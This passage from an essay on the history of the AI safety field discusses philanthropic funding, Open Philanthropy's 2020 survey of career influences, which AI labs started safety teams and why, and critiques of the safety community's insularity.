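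Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to give away about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money for work on AI in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. That is about 150 times Farquhar's estimate of what the whole field spent in 2016.

### What people said had influenced them

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people what had led them into work on risks to the long-term future, including risks from AI. It invited 242 people, and 217 replied. The questionnaire took most of them about three hours, and each could take $200 or direct it to a charity.

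Before showing respondents any list of organisations, the survey asked which four things in their lives had most increased the good they expected to do. About 45–50% of the 867 answers concerned effective altruism, related communities such as LessWrong's, or people in them. The rest included "my mom", an example Open Philanthropy gave, and natural altruism.

Respondents then rated 34 organisations, writers and discussion groups. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, reports that those that did well on every measure were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI, local and university groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. None of the 34 received more than a tenth of the total credit. The gap between the highest and lowest rated was about fortyfold, though Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few would be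 more than a hundred times as influential as the others.

This is good evidence that FHI's staff and Yudkowsky's posts mattered to people who later worked on AI risk. It doesn't show what proportion of the labs' safety researchers they influenced, because the sample came from Open Philanthropy's advisers, who recommended people they already knew, whose careers they considered valuable and who were familiar enough with effective altruism not to find the questions strange. A researcher like Ortega would probably not have been invited. Some respondents worked on pandemics or on recruiting for the movement rather than on AI. Rose also warns that the data consist mainly of success stories, since people the community had put off would not be in the sample.

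Open Philanthropy's own ranking varied greatly with how the question was asked. Respondents ranked it first or second when they chose from the list, but it came 13th or 15th when they wrote down influences unprompted. Open Philanthropy could see who had given each answer, and it was a major funder of the respondents' work. Rose suggested mostly ignoring its ranking.

Open Philanthropy's advisers estimated the expected value of each respondent's career. OpenAI ranked much higher once the analysis took these estimates into account, because its employees tended to get high ones and to credit OpenAI with increasing their impact. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million three years earlier, which makes it hard to treat as an impartial judge of how valuable OpenAI's staff were.

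The typical respondent first came across effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, at about age 20, and came to the advisers' attention two to four years later. DeepMind and OpenAI already had safety researchers by the end of 2016, so the survey is better evidence about the people available when the teams grew than about how the teams started.

Most AI researchers knew much less about AI safety than the community did. When the postdoctoral researcher Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 of them, years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was published, only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*. A lab looking for experienced safety researchers in 2016 would therefore have found few without ties to the community.

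### Labs whose leaders only signed

People from several labs signed FLI's open letter in January 2015, so we can compare what those labs did afterwards. The table also includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were founded later.

| Lab | Signed in 2015 | Leaders who feared a catastrophe early on | Investor, donor or director from the community | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | All three founders | Shane Legg | Jaan Tallinn, until 2014 | One in 2014, a group by 2016 |
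| OpenAI | Elon Musk, before he co-founded it | Sam Altman, Musk | Open Philanthropy, from 2017 | From 2016 |
| Anthropic | – | Dario Amodei | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz | From its founding in 2021 |
| Google Brain | Geoffrey Hinton | None known | None known | About half a researcher in 2016 |
| Facebook | Yann LeCun | None known | Peter Thiel, a director until 2022 | A group from 2025 |
| Vicarious | Both founders | None known | A director who later defended Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant | None known |

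Facebook had staff working on fairness and harmful content well before 2025, but the alignment and safety of advanced AI was not their main job. Its group for that work started with about five researchers, ten years after LeCun signed. Vicarious appears not to have had a safety team before Alphabet bought it in 2022.

A signature evidently did not lead a lab to hire anybody. Neither did attending the Puerto Rico conference, since the founders of Vicarious were there. Wanting to build very capable machines doesn't explain the difference either, because Facebook's laboratory also said it wanted human-level AI. Google Brain is the most useful comparison. It belonged to the same company as DeepMind, and "Concrete Problems" drew half its authors from it. Farquhar still expected Google Brain to spend no more on safety in 2017 than in 2015, while he expected DeepMind's spending to keep rising.

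The three labs that took up safety early all had a leader who was already worried about catastrophe, but they also all had backers from the community, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Worry probably mattered more than backing. Peter Thiel, a MIRI donor, was on Facebook's board the whole time, but he was not afraid of AI and seems to have had no effect on the company's safety research. The table includes nobody who was worried but had no contact with the community, which is the case that would best help separate the two explanations.

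The community also chose which labs to support. Open Philanthropy picked OpenAI partly because it believed the lab's leaders shared its concerns. If a funder backs founders who already care about safety, the labs it funds will have safety teams even if its money and advice change nothing.

### Reasons a lab might have had anyway

The founders' own beliefs fit the pattern best, so less of it can be attributed to the grants, meetings and board seats. The community may still deserve some credit for those beliefs through its writing, since Legg took part in LessWrong and Altman admired Bostrom's book.

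Ordinary engineering problems are a weaker explanation for the first safety teams. Every deep-learning group of the time had systems that, like Amodei's speech recognisers, broke down on unfamiliar data. If such failures were enough to make a company set up a safety team, Facebook and Google Brain should have done it at about the same time as DeepMind. They could leave the problem to their ordinary researchers. Engineering problems became a much stronger explanation once companies were selling chatbots that had to follow instructions.

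Labs also had to compete for staff, and OpenAI's founders valued openness partly because it helped them recruit. So few researchers were interested in alignment in 2016 that a safety team could not have attracted many people. But the chance to work on safety helped attract Amodei, who went on to lead GPT-3, and that hire alone may have justified a team of two or three people.

The community may also have created some of this demand for safety jobs. 80,000 Hours recommends work on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy gave it about £4.4 million in a grant that followed earlier support in January 2023. If this advice leads more applicants to want safety jobs, a lab that hires safety researchers to attract talent is responding indirectly to the community's money. Some effective altruists complain that the same advice has sent many people to labs where they now make AI more capable.

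Wanting to look responsible would have been an odd reason for a lab to start a safety team in 2016. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that an interest in AI safety had seemed "a lot weirder" ten years earlier (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). DeepMind doesn't seem to have sought publicity for its new group, since Business Insider couldn't find out when it had started. Reputation is a more plausible motive for later announcements, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. Some of that team's leaders were certainly sincere, but the company's motives could have differed from theirs.

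### Who decides what counts as safety

The more credit the community deserves for the labs' safety work, the more responsible it is for what that work leaves out. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that effective altruists, people who study human extinction and others with overlapping interests have formed a single community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. The researchers examined the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They warn that its members, who now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, bring shared moral convictions and ideas about evidence with them.

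Open Philanthropy's survey fits this description fairly well. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in its own network to choose promising people, had other advisers score those people's careers, and used the results to decide what to fund next. One of the organisations that came out best was 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy already supported. The survey also found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 leading universities. Such a process is unlikely to find researchers who define the problem differently, though that doesn't make the respondents wrong about AI.

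Farquhar's spending estimates have the same limitation. He left out people working on near-term AI policy, so the estimates exclude spending on problems such as discrimination by hiring software. He also complained, more narrowly, that MIRI's programme was still the largest coherent one in 2016, and argued that more researchers should pursue others, such as the problems in "Concrete Problems".

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to a group of movements that includes effective altruism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a machine meant to do everything, so researchers should instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. In their view, talk of "safe AGI" also helps companies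 avoid accountability for harm they are already doing.

The argument from ancestry is weak, because where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true, and many people worry about advanced AI without belonging to any of these movements. The argument about testing is much stronger, because nobody can write down the assumptions and requirements that a proof of safety needs for a general-purpose system. Companies are building such systems anyway, which is a good reason to employ safety researchers to study how they fail, but it doesn't answer the objection that the systems shouldn't be built. The AI risk community is open to that objection because its conference helped DeepMind find its first large investor and its donors helped pay for Anthropic.

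There are also replies to the charge of narrowness. FLI's 2015 winners worked on subjects ranging from aircraft software to taxation, and Open Philanthropy paid MIRI partly to disagree with the approach Open Philanthropy's own advisers preferred. Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", but says that other donors can correct its blind spots. Many of the groups it supports want most of their money to come from elsewhere. If a group limits Good Ventures' share to half its budget, each dollar it raises from someone else lets it accept another from Good Ventures, so smaller donors influence more money than they give.

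This works only if the other donors make their own decisions. But Coefficient Giving advises dozens of them, including some with billions of dollars to give. Public money is not always separate either. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the funding for the $20 million programme on safe AI systems that the US National Science Foundation set up in 2023.
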